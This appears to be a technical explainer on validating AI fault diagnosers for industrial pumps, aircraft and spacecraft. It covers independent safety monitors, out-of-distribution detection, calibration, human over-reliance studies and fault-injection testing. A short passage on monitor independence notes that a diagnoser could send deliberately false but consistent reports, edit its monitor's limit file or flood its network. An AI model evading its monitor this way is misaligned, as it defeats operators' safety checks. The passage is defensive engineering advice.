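IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, distinguishes the basic process control system from the safety instrumented system. The control system keeps temperatures, pressures and flows in their normal range. The safety system normally has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it stops the process when a measurement crosses a dangerous limit. The standard requires enough separation that a failure in the control system can't compromise the safety system. Designers can assume that protection inside the control system reduces risk by no more than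 a factor of ten, unless that system also meets the safety standard.

Separate sensors matter because a fault in a shared sensor can cause a control failure and also hide it from the safety system. Suppose control failures would overheat the plant once a year if there were no safety system, and the safety system misses one in 200 of them. With separate sensors, the plant overheats about once in 200 years. Now suppose both systems use one temperature sensor, and 5% of control failures happen because it sticks at a low value. The safety system can't detect any of those failures. They alone would overheat the plant once in 20 years, and the safety system's other misses bring the total to about once in 18 years.

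An AI diagnoser belongs on the control side, or on a separate server that can read data from the safety system but not send anything back. It may alert an operator, order maintenance or ask the control system to switch from pump 2 to pump 1. It should not be able to delay a shutdown or change a safety limit.

This arrangement is vulnerable if the diagnoser falsely reports a fault in one of the safety system's own sensors. If a technician then bypasses that sensor, a two-out-of-three vote may become two out of two. In the earlier three-channel example, this change raised the chance of a miss from 0.03% to 1.99%. A technician should therefore test the suspected sensor before bypassing it, or set the vote so that either remaining sensor can stop the process.

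None of the three designs originally had learned diagnosers in mind, so the following placement is a matter of engineering judgement:

| Setting | Where the AI diagnoser sits | What it may trigger | What it should not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | On the ground, or beside the central software | Alerts to engineers, a limited number of switches to spares | Hardware alarms, survival mode |
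| Aircraft | In the maintenance computer or on the ground | Inspections, work orders | Control surfaces, flight computers |
| Industrial plant | On the control side or a separate server | Alarms, maintenance, routine changeovers | Shutdowns, safety limits, bypasses |

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check whether the current readings resemble any of the data a learned diagnoser was trained on. If they don't, the diagnosis may be little better than a guess, even if the diagnoser assigns it a probability of 99%.

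Checking each reading against the range in the training data is a start, but it misses unusual combinations. Suppose that on healthy pumps, vibration rises with motor speed, with a correlation of 0.9. Let s and v be the speed and the vibration, each measured in standard deviations from its average. A standard measure of how unusual the pair is, called the Mahalanobis distance, takes the correlation into account:

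distance² = (s² − 2 × 0.9 × s × v + v²) / (1 − 0.9²)

If the speed and vibration are both 2 above average, the squared distance is 4.2. When the readings follow a bell curve, about one in eight pairs from healthy pumps has a larger squared distance. If the speed is 2 above average but the vibration is 2 below, the squared distance is 80, which healthy pumps would practically never produce. Each reading is unremarkable by itself, but the combination suggests a new problem, perhaps a vibration sensor that has come loose from the housing.

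Engineers can apply the same measure to a neural network's internal values instead of the sensor readings. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish internal monitors, which are part of the learned model, from external ones, which analyse its input, internal values or output. A monitor that analyses the internal values may detect subtler differences, but only if the network has preserved them. Disagreement among several networks, which Mohammadi and colleagues used for their out-of-range warning, is another sign of unfamiliar input.

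The right fallback depends on why the input is unfamiliar. Ferreira and colleagues describe four kinds of threat to camera systems in cars and drones, and each has a rough equivalent for pump 2:

| Kind of input | Example for pump 2 | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty: the right answer isn't among the labels | A cracked impeller, which the diagnoser has never learned | Inspect the pump |
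| Covariate shift: the same condition, but a changed signal | A corroded connector that adds noise | Filter the noise or use a backup sensor |
| Semantic shift: a known fault with a new appearance | A new make of bearing that wears differently | Measure something common to all worn bearings, such as heat |
| Adversarial input: someone has altered the data | An intruder who edits the vibration readings | Compare them with data from a separate path |

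A diagnoser can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. Suppose it makes 1,000 diagnoses, of which 100 are wrong. The monitor flags 100 inputs as unfamiliar, and 30 of the diagnoses for those inputs are wrong. The monitor catches 30 mistakes, but it also stops 70 correct diagnoses and lets the other 70 mistakes through. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar data.

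A machine with a rare fault often produces unfamiliar readings, so a monitor that discards every unfamiliar report would discard some of the most important ones. The result for an unfamiliar reading should be a message such as "unknown condition, inspect the pump", and the control system must not treat it as "healthy".

### Safety gained and availability lost

A monitor that blocked everything would prevent every harmful action, but the diagnoser would then be useless. To measure the tradeoff, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three quantities, each averaged over all the situations in which the system may operate:

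- Safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- Residual hazard = safety with perfect predictions − safety with the monitor
- Availability cost = performance without the monitor − performance with it

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. Suppose each wrong diagnosis that gets through counts as one unit of hazard, and each correct one that the monitor blocks costs one manual inspection. For the 1,000 diagnoses in the last example, three settings might compare as follows:

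| Diagnoses blocked | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| 300 | 60 | 40 | 240 |

Increasing the number of blocks from 100 to 300 doubles the safety gain, but it takes 170 more inspections to catch 30 more mistakes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious the mistakes are.

Some mistakes usually do more harm than others, but Guerin and colleagues found that evaluations of classifiers most often treat them all as equal. Suppose 10 of the 100 wrong diagnoses would overheat the plant, doing 50 units of harm each, while the other 90 would each waste a bearing, doing 1 unit. The total hazard is 590 units. One monitor catches 30 mistakes, but only two of the serious ones, so it removes 128 units, or 22% of the hazard. Another catches only 12 mistakes, but nine are serious, so it removes 453 units, or 77%, even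 though it would rank far lower by the usual count of detected errors.

Safety gain can also be negative, because a wrong block may be dangerous. The monitor on Flight 903 made the aircraft less safe when it intervened. The results apply only to the diagnoser and conditions tested. Guerin and colleagues warn that the same monitor may perform quite differently with another model, so engineers need to repeat the evaluation after retraining the diagnoser.

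### Monitors that depend on the diagnoser

In February 2005, two of the four engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled fuel transfer, with the healthier one in charge. According to the AAIB's *Air Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), a summary by Britain's air accident investigators, some outputs of the computer in charge had failed, which stopped the automatic transfer. Faults in its data connections also kept the usual warnings from reaching the crew. The aircraft landed safely at Amsterdam on three engines.

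A separate device, the fuel data concentrator, measured the fuel levels and could generate its own low-level warning, but the crew never received that warning. AAIB's *AAR 4/2007 Airbus A340-642, G-VATL, 9 February 2005* (2007) explains that the flight warning computer ignored this device as long as at least one fuel computer appeared to be working. The backup warning had its own source of data, but it could reach the crew only if the fuel computers reported their own failure.

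Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had more sensor data and could judge the levels more accurately. *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report*, from the CAA, the British aviation regulator, lists a recommendation that low-fuel warnings be independent of the systems that control and display the fuel. Littlewood and Rushby also propose a better rule, monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight and would probably cause few false alarms.

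A monitor depends completely on the diagnoser if it receives only the diagnoser's message. Suppose pump 2's monitor reads only "vibration 9.8, worn bearing, 97% certain". It will respond to this message in the same way whether the bearing is worn or sound, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. It can reject a message that contradicts itself, such as one that gives a high motor speed for a pump that is switched off, but it will approve any false report that is internally consistent. A power meter on a separate wire could give different readings for a worn bearing and a sound one.

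Independence matters most if a report could be deliberately false, because such a report would probably be consistent.

A monitor with separate sensors still isn't independent if the diagnoser can affect it in other ways. The diagnoser might have permission to edit the file that holds the monitor's limits, or its messages might overload the network that the monitor uses. Engineers can look for such links in a simulation by replacing the diagnoser's output with false but consistent reports and checking whether the monitor still blocks dangerous actions. A similar test on the A340, with an engine's tank running dry while a fuel computer reported itself healthy, would have shown that the low-level warning never reached the cockpit.

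## Testing the suspected part and acting under doubt

An independent monitor can keep a false report from doing harm, but someone still has to find out whether pump 2's bearing is sound. Testing the pump is the most direct way. The tests range from pressing a button to cutting the bearing open, and the stronger ones usually cost more and disturb more of the evidence.

### From a button press to a teardown

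The table lists five tests, starting with the cheapest. It assumes that only one thing is wrong and that pump 1 keeps running while pump 2 stands still.

| Test | Result | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the vibration sensor's built-in test | Fails again | A momentary glitch |
| | Passes | A lasting fault in the circuits that the test covers |
| Stop pump 2 for a minute | Reading stays high | Pump 2 as the source of the reading |
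| | Reading drops to almost zero | A sensor stuck high, or vibration from pump 1 |
| Exchange the sensors of pumps 1 and 2 | High reading moves to pump 1 | Pump 2 and its cable |
| | High reading stays at pump 2 | The sensor |
| Run the bearing on a test bench | Runs roughly | A sound bearing, unless removal damaged it |
| | Runs smoothly | Any fault that appears under the bench's conditions |
| Take the bearing apart | Pit in the steel | A sound bearing |
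| | No pit | Visible damage to the surfaces inspected |

Built-in tests are weak evidence because the suspected equipment partly tests itself. After the dives of Qantas 72, investigators read the test memory of the unit that had sent the false data. According to the ATSB, the memory held no fault records from the flight, although there should have been several. The routine hourly temperature records also stopped when the trouble began, so the failure had probably affected the unit's record-keeping.

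Stopping the pump can expose a stuck sensor in a minute, but it can't distinguish a worn bearing from a loose bolt, because the shaking stops in both cases. Running the pump at several speeds may help, because a pit in the bearing causes knocks at a rate proportional to the shaft's speed, while a loose mounting often shakes most at one particular speed.

The sensor exchange can also make the high reading disappear from both pumps. The connector was then probably at fault, because unplugging and reconnecting it may scrape a dirty contact clean. To check for this, the technician can unplug and reconnect the original sensor before exchanging anything. Swapping parts also puts the good sensor at risk. If a short circuit in pump 2's cable destroyed the first sensor, it may destroy the good one too.

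A bench test can create a fault or indicate one that isn't there. Another unit of the Qantas type failed in flight in December 2008, and engineers later tested it module by module. They found a faulty resistor that had passed a check at the start of the test, and the ATSB reports that the testing probably damaged it. Mistakes in the test procedure caused several other failures on the bench. To guard against such mistakes, the engineers tried some of the tests for the first unit on a third unit with the same configuration.

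The order of the tests matters because some of them can't be undone. The Qantas 72 investigators left tests that might disturb evidence until last where they could. For example, they checked how the unit responded to electromagnetic interference before removing its covers, because reseating the circuit boards might have changed the response. For pump 2, this means recording the vibration and the bearing's temperature before touching the bolts, and tightening the bolts before removing the bearing.

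### No fault found

When a part removed as faulty passes its workshop test, maintainers record "no fault found", though the term's exact meaning varies. *Guidelines for the Reduction of No Fault Found (NFF)* (2008), from the aviation standards body ARINC, applies it to equipment removed for reasons that maintenance cannot verify. *A research study of no fault found (NFF) in the Royal Air Force* (Hockley and Lacey, 2017) also includes faults that nobody can reproduce on the aircraft, whether or not anyone removes a part.

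The rate depends on how it is defined. Suppose a fleet generates 400 work orders, 100 of them lead to a removal, and 30 of the removed parts pass their tests. The rate is 30% as a share of removals and 7.5% as a share of work orders.

Reliable public rates are hard to find. An undated Cranfield University article, *What are the safety implications of no fault found?*, describes using three AI methods to search maintenance work orders for no-fault-found cases. Together, the methods classified 23.7% of the orders this way, and the most any single method classified was 20.35%. These figures are predictions from written records, so they depend on what maintainers chose to write.

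Maintainers often don't record that they failed to find a fault. Hockley and Lacey interviewed more than 70 people who maintained seven types of RAF aircraft, and they give no overall rate because the true level is so hard to determine. Some maintainers saw finding no fault as an admission of defeat, and others were under pressure to show that they had done something. They might write "tested satis", which conceals that a test had found nothing. A fitter might also replace a part that was not the cause, and the record would then show a repaired fault.

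Other practices raise the rate without any false report from the diagnoser. RAF maintainers quite often replaced several units at once to get an aircraft flying again. If they replaced three units to cure one fault, two would normally pass their workshop tests. Where spares were short, some maintainers replaced whichever parts they had in stock. The stores then ordered more of those parts, and nobody ordered the part that was needed.

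The 23.7% rate includes sound parts that the diagnoser wrongly called faulty, sound parts that the fitter replaced by mistake, and faulty parts that passed the test, so it doesn't mean that 23.7% of fault reports were false.

### Why a faulty part can pass

*No Fault Found events in maintenance engineering Part 2* (Khan, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey of the aerospace industry that ranked intermittent faults as the main cause of no-fault-found results, and built-in tests and software among the least likely causes. The RAF maintainers suspected software much more often. Both findings rest on what people in the industry believe, so the disagreement is hard to resolve.

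The physical causes are better understood. Vibration rubs a connector's metal contacts together, and on tin-plated contacts this builds up an oxide layer that raises the electrical resistance. According to Khan and colleagues, the resulting interruptions typically last less than a few hundred nanoseconds. Pure tin can also grow fine metal whiskers that cause a short circuit and then melt or break off, which removes the evidence. Damaged wiring is another common cause. A technician who tests one wire at a time on a stationary aircraft may miss a break that opens only under vibration, or a fault between two wires, and then blame the unit at the end of the wire.

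A workshop can reproduce some of these conditions. Hockley and Lacey describe parts that showed no faults in ordinary tests but did in an environmental chamber, which controls conditions such as temperature. The maintainers accepted that no bench test could reproduce the forces of a hard turn in flight.

Suppose the report that pump 2 has a failing bearing is 50% likely to be true, and half of all failing bearings grind only when hot. A cold bench test misses those but detects 95% of the rest, or 47.5% of all failing bearings, and it passes 99% of sound ones. If the bearing passes, the report is still 35% likely to be true. If the technician heats the bearing first and the test then detects 95% of all failing bearings, a pass lowers the probability to 5%.

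Some faults come and go for no visible reason, and the only way to catch them is to test for longer. If a fault appears at random once every ten hours on average, a one-hour test will miss it 90% of the time. The technician would have to run the test for 30 hours to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

A part's history can reveal a fault that a single test missed. Maintainers call a part a "rogue unit" if it keeps coming back with the same complaint and keeps passing its tests. Carroll, writing as an airline's reliability manager in *Component No Fault Found*, recommends tracking parts by serial number to find them. If false reports led to the removal of one sound unit in 20 each year, at random, only about one in 50,000 would come off three times in a year by chance, so a unit with three removals probably has a real fault that the workshop can't reproduce. If the complaints stay with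 the aircraft when the unit is changed, the wiring is more likely to be at fault than the unit. *The Right Stuff for Aging Electronics/Intermittence/No Fault Found* (2019) argues that if a device's no-fault-found rate rises as it ages, it most likely has a physical fault.

AirAsia Flight QZ8501, an Airbus A320, crashed into the Java Sea on 28 December 2014, killing 162 people. The investigation blamed the combination of an intermittent fault and the crew's actions. A solder joint had cracked in the electronics of the system that limits how far the rudder can move. DW's *AirAsia final report blames crew, computer fault* (2015) reports that the crack had caused 23 malfunctions in the preceding year. According to AeroInside's *Indonesia Asia A320 over Java Sea on Dec 28th 2014*, the intervals between them had been getting shorter, but the airline's analysis of its maintenance data had not resolved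 the problem. The fault came back four times on the last flight. After the fourth time, the flight recorder showed a pattern consistent with resetting the flight computers' circuit breakers, and the autopilot disconnected. Taken alone, any one of the 23 earlier malfunctions could have seemed a nuisance to maintainers, but the shrinking intervals suggested that the defect was getting worse.

### Checking a prediction

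If the bearing is replaced today, no one will find out whether it would have failed within three weeks, as predicted. Leaving it in place would test the prediction, but pump 2 may seize. HAL proposed the same kind of test when it suggested reinstalling the AE-35 unit and waiting to see whether it failed.

A teardown gives a partial answer. Suppose the fitter finds a pit of 4 square millimetres, and bearings of this type usually fail when a pit reaches 20. If pits double in size every week, this pit would have reached 20 in 2.3 weeks, and the prediction was reasonable, but if they double every two weeks, it would have taken 4.6 weeks, and the prediction was false. The conclusion depends on the growth rate, which engineers have to learn from bearings left running.

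Engineers can test the diagnoser's predictions by leaving bearings running where failure is harmless. The plant might have pumps that only circulate water in a storage tank, or a test rig that can run removed bearings under the same load. Suppose engineers leave 20 bearings running after the diagnoser has predicted failure within three weeks, and 14 fail in that time. The prediction was right 70% of the time, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. They should also watch some bearings for which the diagnoser predicted no failure. If 70% of those failed too, the predictions would not help engineers identify which bearings will fail.

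Engineers should choose at random which bearings to leave running. If fitters replace the worst-looking ones and leave the rest, the diagnoser will look less accurate than it is. Pumps that can fail without causing harm may also carry lighter loads than pump 2, so their bearings might last longer.

If the diagnoser gives probabilities, engineers can check its calibration, meaning whether events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. This takes many predictions with known outcomes. For example:

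| Stated probability of failure | Predictions | Failures | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 22 | 11% |
| 50% | 60 | 29 | 48% |
| 90% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

The diagnoser is well calibrated at 10% and 50% but overconfident at 90%. Until engineers correct it, the operator should read "90%" as about 60%.

A diagnoser can be perfectly calibrated and still useless, for example if 10 out of 100 bearings fail and it gives every bearing a 10% chance. The Brier score is a common measure that penalises this. It is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so lower scores are better. This diagnoser scores 0.09. Another diagnoser might give 90% to ten bearings, of which nine fail, and about 1% to the other 90, of which one fails. It is equally well calibrated but scores 0.019.

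### When to act

The operator of pump 2 usually has to decide what to do before anyone can confirm whether the report is true. The right decision depends on how likely the fault is and how much harm would come from acting on a false report or ignoring a true one.

Let p be the probability that the bearing is failing, given all the evidence so far. Let A be the loss from a needless action, such as replacing a sound bearing, and M the loss from a missed fault. Both are extra losses compared with making the right decision. Acting is a mistake only if the bearing is sound, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × A. Waiting is a mistake only if the bearing is failing, so its expected loss is p × M. The operator should therefore act when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × A, which rearranges to

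p > A / (A + M)

If a needless replacement costs 1 unit and a missed fault costs 50, replacing the bearing is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is above 1/51, or about 2%. A report that is 8.7% likely to be true, as in the example of 100,000 checks, therefore still justifies a replacement. Replacing the bearing after each of the 1,094 reports would waste 999 units, while ignoring them all would cost 95 × 50, or 4,750.

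The losses are usually rough estimates, so it helps to know how wrong they could be without changing the decision. At a fault probability of 8.7%, acting is better if the loss from a missed fault is at least 10.5 times the loss from a needless action. The rule also assumes that the action would fix the fault. If a loose bolt is shaking the pump, a new bearing won't help, so the operator needs the probability of a worn bearing in particular.

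A reversible step can be better than either acting or waiting. Suppose the operator can switch to pump 1 and have someone inspect pump 2 in the morning. This costs 0.1 units if the bearing is sound, because the plant has no spare pump overnight, and 0.5 if it is failing, because the inspection delays the repair:

| Option | Loss if sound | Loss if failing | Expected loss at 8.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
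| Keep running pump 2 | 0 | 50 | 4.35 |
| Replace the bearing now | 1 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Switch to pump 1 and inspect | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.13 |

Switching is the best option when the probability is between about 0.2% and 64%. Above 64%, the operator should replace the bearing immediately. Howard's call on STS-51-F had a similar advantage, since the crew could have enabled the limits again.

How reversible a step is depends on the equipment. If pump 1 fails to start once in 50 times, and losing all cooling counts as a loss of 50 units, stopping pump 2 before starting pump 1 adds an average loss of 1 unit, which makes switching worse than replacing the bearing. Starting pump 1 first, as the monitor's rule for pump 2 requires, avoids this loss.

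If there is no spare pump, the operator may want another test before replacing the bearing. The test is worthwhile only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a test passes 99% of sound bearings but detects only 60% of failing ones. After a pass, the probability of a failing bearing drops from 8.7% to 3.7%, which is still above the 2% threshold, so the operator should replace the bearing without testing it. With these losses, a test must detect at least 79% of failing bearings before a pass justifies leaving the bearing in place.

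If the bearing passes a test that detects 95% of failing bearings, the probability that it is failing drops to about 0.5%. If the test took no time, it would reduce the expected loss from 0.91 to 0.23 units, so it would be worth up to 0.68 units. But a failing bearing may seize while the operator waits. If the chance of that is 10% per day, the expected loss is 0.64 units with a one-day test and 1.01 with a two-day test. The one-day test is therefore worth up to 0.27 units, and the two-day test is worse than replacing the bearing at once.

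### How people respond to false alarms

Even if the rule is right, it can be hard to follow. Fitters who act on every report will find a sound bearing about ten times out of eleven, and they may start to ignore the reports. If they ignored one in ten at random, they would save 100 units of needless work but lose 475 units through missed faults.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley measured how false alarms and misses change people's behaviour. The technical report became a much-cited journal paper in 2007. It distinguishes compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (leaving the equipment alone when no alarm sounds). One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and misses to reduce only reliance.

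Thirty-two students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching for failures on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. A failure occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help, and another had an alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's gave none but missed 32 failures. Each faulty alarm was therefore right in 60% of trials.

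| Alarm | Average time to respond to a failure | True alarms accepted | False alarms accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | – | – |
| Always right | 0.42 s | 96% | – |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 s | 93% | 35% |
| Many misses | 0.88 s | 100% | – |

Students whose alarm often went off falsely took more than twice as long to respond as students with no alarm, and were worse at distinguishing failures from normal readings. Dixon and colleagues think these students were double-checking the gauge before they answered. They still accepted about a third of the false alarms. Of the alarms they agreed with, 77% were true, compared with 56% of all alarms, which is a modest gain for a human check.

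False alarms reduced reliance too. This group's alarm never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. But during those periods they followed the target less accurately than students whose alarm was always right, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Misses reduced only reliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses and may make people distrust the whole system.

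Other studies disagree about whether false alarms or misses do more harm. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* cites research in which false alarms typically reduced trust less than misses. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that most studies that found false alarms worse used difficult tasks, and that one comparison of easily visible mistakes found similar effects on trust. The consequences may matter as well, since braking unnecessarily only delays a train. In the driving experiments of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people ignored warnings that included false alarms whether the system's overall reliability was high or low.

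Rare faults make the problem worse. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed doctors who used an AI system to find bleeding in the brain, and many considered its false alarms a major practical barrier. It describes an "accuracy paradox", in which a technically acceptable detector seems poor to its users because most of its alerts are false. Pump 2's diagnoser would have the same problem.

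People can also trust AI advice too much. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users rated their trust in an AI assistant. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they accepted wrong advice most often if their trust was 9 or 10, and rejected correct advice most often if it was below 5. But trust doesn't fully predict behaviour. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, its correlation with following advice was only 0.45. Participants followed 75% of the correct advice and 68% of the wrong advice, so their agreement was almost no evidence that the advice was right.

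The most worrying result for human oversight comes from Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The physicians had read that the system was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

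The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported without prompting that the system had got worse, and 37.5% did so when asked about changes. Half of the physicians had to make their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, which is often recommended to keep people alert. Their first answers didn't get significantly worse during the experiment, but many changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice. On the last ten sounds, this group scored 52%, while those who saw the advice first scored 65%. The physicians also lost confidence in their own judgement, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves rather than the AI.

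The system's decline in this experiment was unusually fast, and the physicians couldn't examine a patient. A fitter can open the pump and see the bearing, which should make wrong advice easier to recognise. But one fitter may see only a few reports a year, too few to notice a gradual decline. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better able to detect a malfunction because they can monitor many cases. The operator of many pumps could do the same by recording what fitters find after every report. If fitters normally confirm about 9 reports out of 100 each month, a month with one confirmation or none would happen by chance only about once in 850 months. Such a month would be a good reason to examine the diagnoser.

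## What testing can prove about a verified diagnosis

Fitters' records can reveal a failing diagnoser, but only once the operator relies on it. Before that, the operator of pump 2 needs evidence that the diagnoser and the check on it are reliable enough together. Suppose the plant can tolerate one confirmed false report per 100,000 hours, meaning one that blames a sound bearing and still passes the check.

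### Clean hours

The most direct test is to run both on sound pumps and wait for a confirmed false report. If such reports arrive at random, the earlier rule of 3/n also works with hours in place of trials: after T hours without one, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/T per hour. Showing with that confidence that the rate is below one per 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without a confirmed false report, which is about 34 years on one pump or four months on 100.

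One confirmed false report during the test raises the required test time to 474,000 hours, and a second raises it to 630,000. Even a system with a true rate of one false report per 200,000 hours, half the rate the plant allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 hours without one.

Testing the diagnoser and the check separately may not save time. Suppose the diagnoser alone gives a false report every 100 hours, and the check must confirm no more than one in 1,000 of them. Showing that the check meets this limit takes 3,000 false reports with none confirmed. Collecting them takes 300,000 hours, which saves no time over testing the two together. Multiplying the two separate false-alarm rates would be faster, but it is valid only if the errors are independent.

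### Butler and Finelli's argument

Butler and Finelli made a similar argument about life-critical software in 1993. Testing for a limit of one failure per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is 34 years even with 10,000 computers running at once.

They also considered two ways around the problem. The first is to use reliability growth models, which predict future failures from the gaps between past ones. These gaps get longer as programmers correct faults, and at such low failure rates they become too long to observe. The second is to combine several less reliable programs and multiply their failure rates, but measuring how often the programs fail together takes as long as testing the complete system.

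The argument applies to testing alone, and several replies combine testing with other evidence. Strigini and Povyakalo showed in 2013 how to do this when engineers have some reason, such as a mathematical proof, to believe that a program has no faults at all. Let π be the probability that it is fault-free, before any testing. A fault-free program always passes the test. If a faulty one passes with probability x, it gets through the test and another period of the same length with probability x². For a program that has passed, the chance of another clean period is therefore

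(π + (1 − π)x²) / (π + (1 − π)x)

Nobody knows x, so the cautious choice is the value that makes the result smallest. That value lies between the extremes, because a very faulty program would probably have failed the test, and a slightly faulty one will probably also survive the next period.

| Probability of being fault-free before the test | Chance of another equally long clean period |
|---|---|
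| 50% | at least 83% |
| 90% | at least 97.4% |
| 99% | at least 99.7% |

If the future period is much longer than the test, the guarantee falls towards the original probability. For a plant that tests for a year and then runs for 40, the guarantee is only slightly higher than the original 90%.

Like Littlewood and Rushby's possibly perfect channel, this method suits a simple monitor better than a learned diagnoser. For a learned diagnoser, engineers can instead use evidence from earlier versions or similar machines, but they have to justify how far that evidence applies to the new system.

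### Fault injection on ADAPT

A test on sound pumps can't show how often the system misses a fault. Waiting for bearings to fail may take years, so engineers create faults on purpose, which they call fault injection. A well-documented example is ADAPT, the Advanced Diagnostics and Prognostics Testbed at NASA's Ames Research Center. It is a working electrical power system with three sets of lead-acid batteries, two inverters that supply alternating current, and loads such as lamps, fans and a pump. Kurtoglu, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *First International Diagnosis Competition*, describe how engineers use it. In outline, a test goes like this:

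1. The engineers choose a starting configuration and the commands to send during the run.
2. They choose a component, a fault and a time, for example a relay that sticks open after two minutes.
3. They inject the fault. They can do it by hand, by tripping a circuit breaker or partly closing a valve to reduce the pump's flow. They can also do it in software, by blocking a command or altering a sensor's data. A third way is to install a part that is already broken, such as a blown bulb.
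4. The diagnoser receives the commands and the sensor readings, but not the record of the injection.
5. A scoring program compares the diagnoser's reports with that record.

A report before the injection is a false alarm, and no report by the end of the test is a missed fault. Because the engineers injected the fault, they know which part is faulty without dismantling anything. They can also test whether the system isolates the right fault, because a partly closed valve and an altered flow reading may look alike on the flow sensor but need different diagnoses.

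### The 2009 competition

In 2009, NASA and the Palo Alto Research Center invited other teams to test their programs on recordings from ADAPT and on simulated digital circuits. Twelve programs took part. Nine diagnosed a simplified version of ADAPT with 37 components, which received no commands during a run, so any noticeable change in the readings came from a fault. Six tried the full version, with 173 components and relays that opened and closed on command. It had 40 fault-free scenarios and 80 with one, two or three faults. The table gives the results for the full version, as counts worked out from the published rates:

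| Program | Method | Scenarios with a false alarm | Scenarios with no fault detected | Correct, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProADAPT | Probabilistic model | 3 | 11 | 106 |
| StanfordDA | Optimisation | 14 | 4 | 102 |
| HyDE | Physical model | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Wizards of Oz | Physical model | 24 | 7 | 89 |
| RODON | Physical model | 26 | 7 | 87 |
| Fault Buster | Statistics and a neural network | 57 | 12 | 51 |

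"Correct" here means only that the program detected a fault when there was one. It might still have blamed the wrong component.

Normal switching caused some of the false alarms. In one scenario, a relay received a command to open, and 51 milliseconds later its position sensor still read "closed". The next reading, half a second later, was "open". A program that didn't allow for this delay would report a stuck relay. RODON gave a false alarm in only two of the 62 scenarios on the simplified system, but in 26 of 120 on the full one. Its false-alarm rate on equipment that never switches would have been a poor guide to its performance on switching equipment.

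Settings mattered as much as the method, so test results for HyDE would mean little without them. Two people separately adapted HyDE to the simplified system. One version waited for the readings to settle before making a diagnosis. It gave no false alarms, but it missed 15 of 32 faults and took 13 seconds on average to detect the others. The other version didn't wait. It missed two faults and took 0.13 seconds to detect the others, but it gave a false alarm in seven scenarios.

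Even the best results fall well short of what pump 2 needs. HyDE gave no false alarms in 40 fault-free scenarios, but its true false-alarm rate could still be 7% per scenario. Of ProADAPT's 71 detection reports, 68 were true, a predictive value of 96%, but two thirds of the scenarios contained a fault. ProADAPT gave a false alarm in two of the 40 fault-free scenarios and detected a fault in 68 of the other 80. At those rates, if only one scenario in 1,000 contained a fault, fewer than 2% of its reports would be true.

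Familiarity with the testbed may also have helped. ProADAPT and StanfordDA came from teams with earlier funded experience of ADAPT, so the organisers named RODON the official winner. Results improved in later rounds. NASA (2011) reports that three programs gave false alarms in 0.4% to 2.6% of scenarios in 2011, although the systems and scenarios may not be comparable with those of 2009.

The injected faults were easier to diagnose than many real ones. Each appeared abruptly and lasted until the end of the run, and the organisers chose among the faults with equal probability instead of by how often parts really fail. There were no slowly developing faults or intermittent ones, such as a worn bearing that grinds only when hot. Nobody used the third method of injection, installing a part that was already broken.

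### Searching for the boundary

A fixed list of scenarios can also miss the conditions between them. If a machine has five valves and each can stick in any of ten positions, there are 100,000 combinations, far too many to try on real hardware. The researchers He and Schumann use a program called SYSAI to choose which combinations to simulate.

SYSAI begins with a few random simulations and fits a statistical model to the results. The model predicts what the diagnoser will do under untried conditions. SYSAI then runs the next simulation near the predicted boundary between two results, such as "alarm" and "no alarm", corrects the model and repeats. In the battery simulations described earlier, this put most of the runs close to the line that separated the starting voltages and switch-off times that triggered the low-voltage alarm from those that didn't. The line was curved, so a few tests at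 round numbers could easily have misplaced it. The same search can find conditions that fit two diagnoses at once, where the engineers may need another sensor.

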